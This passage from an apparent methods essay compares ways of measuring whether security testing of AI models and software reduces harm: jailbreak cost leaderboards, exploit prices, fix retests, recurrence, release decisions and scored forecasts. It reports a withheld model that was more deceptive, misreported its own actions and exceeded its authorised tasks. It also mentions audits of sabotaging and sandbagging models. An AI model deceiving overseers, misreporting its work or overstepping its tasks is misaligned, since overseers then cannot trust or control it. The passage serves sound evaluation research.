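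FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, solved part of the comparison problem by using the same attacks on every model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. Like the 3/n bound, the $14,000 figure depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, and the true cost could be far higher. An expert could also succeed for less than the toolkit estimates, and FAR.AI warns that the estimates are not market prices.

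Software exploits have market prices, although buyers rarely reveal what they pay. Zerodium, a company that bought exploits for resale, advertised up to $1 million for a remote takeover of an iPhone in 2015 and up to $2 million in early 2019. The increase is consistent with iPhones becoming harder to attack, but the second offer was also for a more demanding attack, one that needed no action by the phone's owner. Later in 2019, Zerodium cut some of its iPhone prices because sellers were offering so many exploits, which is evidence against iPhones becoming steadily harder to attack. Prices can also rise because governments have more money to spend on hacking, even if exploits are no harder to find.

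### Retests and recurrence

An independent retest shows what percentage of fixes hold. If testers get around 9 of 30 fixes, 70% have held. The records should include how much time the testers had and whether they tried variants of each attack. They should also include who chose the fixes for retesting, because a developer will be tempted to offer its best ones.

Recurrence is the share of fixed kinds of flaw that reappear in a later version. If a developer fixed 12 kinds of flaw in one version and testers find 3 of them in the next, recurrence is 25%. The result depends heavily on how broadly the programme defines a kind. Nearly every large C program will have a recurrence if all memory errors count as one kind, while almost nothing will recur if every faulty line counts as its own kind. The programme should therefore define the kinds before the second test.

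Maddie Stone's zero-day review at Google was a recurrence study of this sort for software. For AI, OpenAI has used the same graders to track each kind of misbehaviour across releases. Calculator hacking, for example, persisted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but this is a failed fix only if OpenAI tried to remove the behaviour between those releases.

Flaws can also recur across companies. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which defences exist. This suggests that some developers had not adopted protections that their competitors already used. But FAR.AI built its toolkit from known jailbreak techniques, so it was unlikely to find any other kind of weakness.

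### Decisions that a test changed

Some tests lead a developer to delay, restrict or cancel a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its own actions and tended to exceed its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations that OpenAI did not name.

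This is good evidence that the tests influenced OpenAI, since the company gave up a planned product and cited the results. The summer's incidents may also have contributed to the decision, and the same results might not have stopped a release a year earlier. Because the tests were internal, outside evaluators can't take credit.

It is much weaker evidence of reduced harm. The harm averted is the harm the model would have done in use, minus the harm from whatever people used instead. Nobody can observe the harm the model would have done, and the harm from the alternatives isn't zero, because customers could keep using the older model or switch to a competitor's. A model that stays inside the company can also cause harm there, as happened in the Hugging Face intrusion. A cancelled release may also only be postponed. By December AISI was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

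A developer could routinely measure how often test results influence its releases by writing down each release plan before seeing the results and comparing it with what it then did. The measure is the share of plans that the results changed. A high share is not always a good sign, because a reckless developer has more plans that need changing than a careful one. A false alarm that stops the release of a harmless model also counts as a success.

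Evaluators could also record their advice. In Anthropic's exercise, the auditor noted for each saboteur that he would "try hard to block broad deployment". If auditors recorded their advice on real models, outsiders could check how often developers followed it.

### Forecasts scored after release

Scored forecasts penalise false alarms as well as missed problems. Before release, the evaluator records a predicted rate and the exact method for measuring the outcome. After release, someone applies that method to real use. Williams and colleagues describe each error as a factor, the larger of

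forecast / actual and actual / forecast

If the forecast is 2 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate is 8, the error is a factor of 4. A forecast of 32 would also be off by a factor of 4. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation adds half a case to each count and one to the number of conversations, so zero cases in 100,000 conversations becomes a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

A forecast should also beat a simple alternative, such as assuming that the rate stays the same as the previous model's. If that rate was 10 per 100,000, this assumption would have been off by a factor of only 1.25. OpenAI's simulations did not beat it on average for GPT-5.4. They did better than forecasts based on OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, but the evidence is thin. They were closer in six of nine categories, and the p-value of 0.047 was just under the usual 5% threshold.

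The timing of a forecast matters as much as its accuracy. OpenAI's researchers finalised their GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the results from real use, so they could not adjust the forecasts to fit. But the forecasts reflected a change the researchers made to their software after the model's release, so the final numbers could not have informed the decision to release it. A developer could show that it made its forecasts beforehand by depositing them with an outside body.

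Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose an evaluator forecasts 30 cases per 100,000, the developer fixes the problem before release, and the actual rate is 2 per 100,000. The forecast was useful, but it scores as too high by a factor of 15. The evaluator should therefore make a new forecast for the released version and keep the original forecast as a record of what the fix may have achieved.

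The public Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published software vulnerability in the next 30 days. A bounty programme could make similar predictions and check them against actual exploitation. If it gives each of 200 flaws a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers should exploit about ten. This check would show whether the programme can tell which flaws matter, but not how many attacks its fixes prevented.

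### Confidentiality and cost

Developers and laboratories already hold much of the data for these measures. They did at NIAP too, but nondisclosure agreements and a tight budget hindered even simple counts. A programme can avoid the nondisclosure problem by specifying in its contracts, before testing begins, which figures it will publish. Totals are usually enough. A programme can calculate an escape rate from the number of flaws in each version without describing any of them. Williams and colleagues worked from private conversations but published only rates and comparisons. Readers may still be able to identify a vendor from small totals, so a scheme that tests one firewall a year would have to combine several years of results.

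Too much anonymity makes figures hard to interpret, as with AISI's two unnamed systems. AISI could give each developer a permanent code letter so that readers could follow one company's safeguards over time without knowing its name. But there are so few leading developers that readers might guess it.

These measures take very different amounts of work. Adding a date and a version number to each report takes almost none, while auditing exercises need skilled people. The team in the sandbagging exercise had 240 person-hours for its five models, or 48 for each, and another team had to build the models first. Anthropic's audit took only two hours of human time because software did most of the work, but the saboteurs weren't hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and agent, and reusing them saves money, although developers could then tune their auditing tools to those 14 behaviours.

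A programme with little money could start by recording dates, versions and release decisions, and then retest a random sample of its fixes. If 40 of 50 sampled fixes hold, the share of all its fixes that hold is probably between about 70% and 90%. A sample of this size is large enough to reveal a serious problem, and retesting it costs much less than retesting every fix.

### The measures side by side

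The table shows where each measure falls in the chain from a test to less harm. Changed decisions can affect whether a flaw ever reaches users, although they are not a step in that chain.

| Measure | Link in the chain | Data needed | Main bias | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape rate | Test | Date, version and finder of each flaw | Looks low when few outsiders search or little time has passed | Both, but easier for software |
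| Seeded flaws | Test | Planted and real flaws found, false alarms | Planted flaws may be easier to find | Software |
| Auditing exercises | Test | Hidden behaviours found, false alarms, hours spent | Trained-in behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones | AI |
| Effort to find the next flaw | Between fixes and fewer successful attacks | Hours or cost, skills, tools, failed attempts | Changes with testers' skill and, for prices, with demand | Both |
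| Independent retests | Fix | Fixes retested, variants tried, time allowed | Developers may choose which fixes to retest | Both |
| Recurrence | Fix, across versions | Kind of each fixed flaw, results for later versions | Depends on how broadly a kind is defined | Both |
| Changed decisions | Release decision, outside the chain | Plan before the test, decision afterwards | Counts false alarms as successes | Both, but mostly AI so far |
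| Scored forecasts | Whichever outcome the evaluator forecasts | Dated forecast, fixed method, results from real use | A warning can prevent the outcome it predicts | Both |
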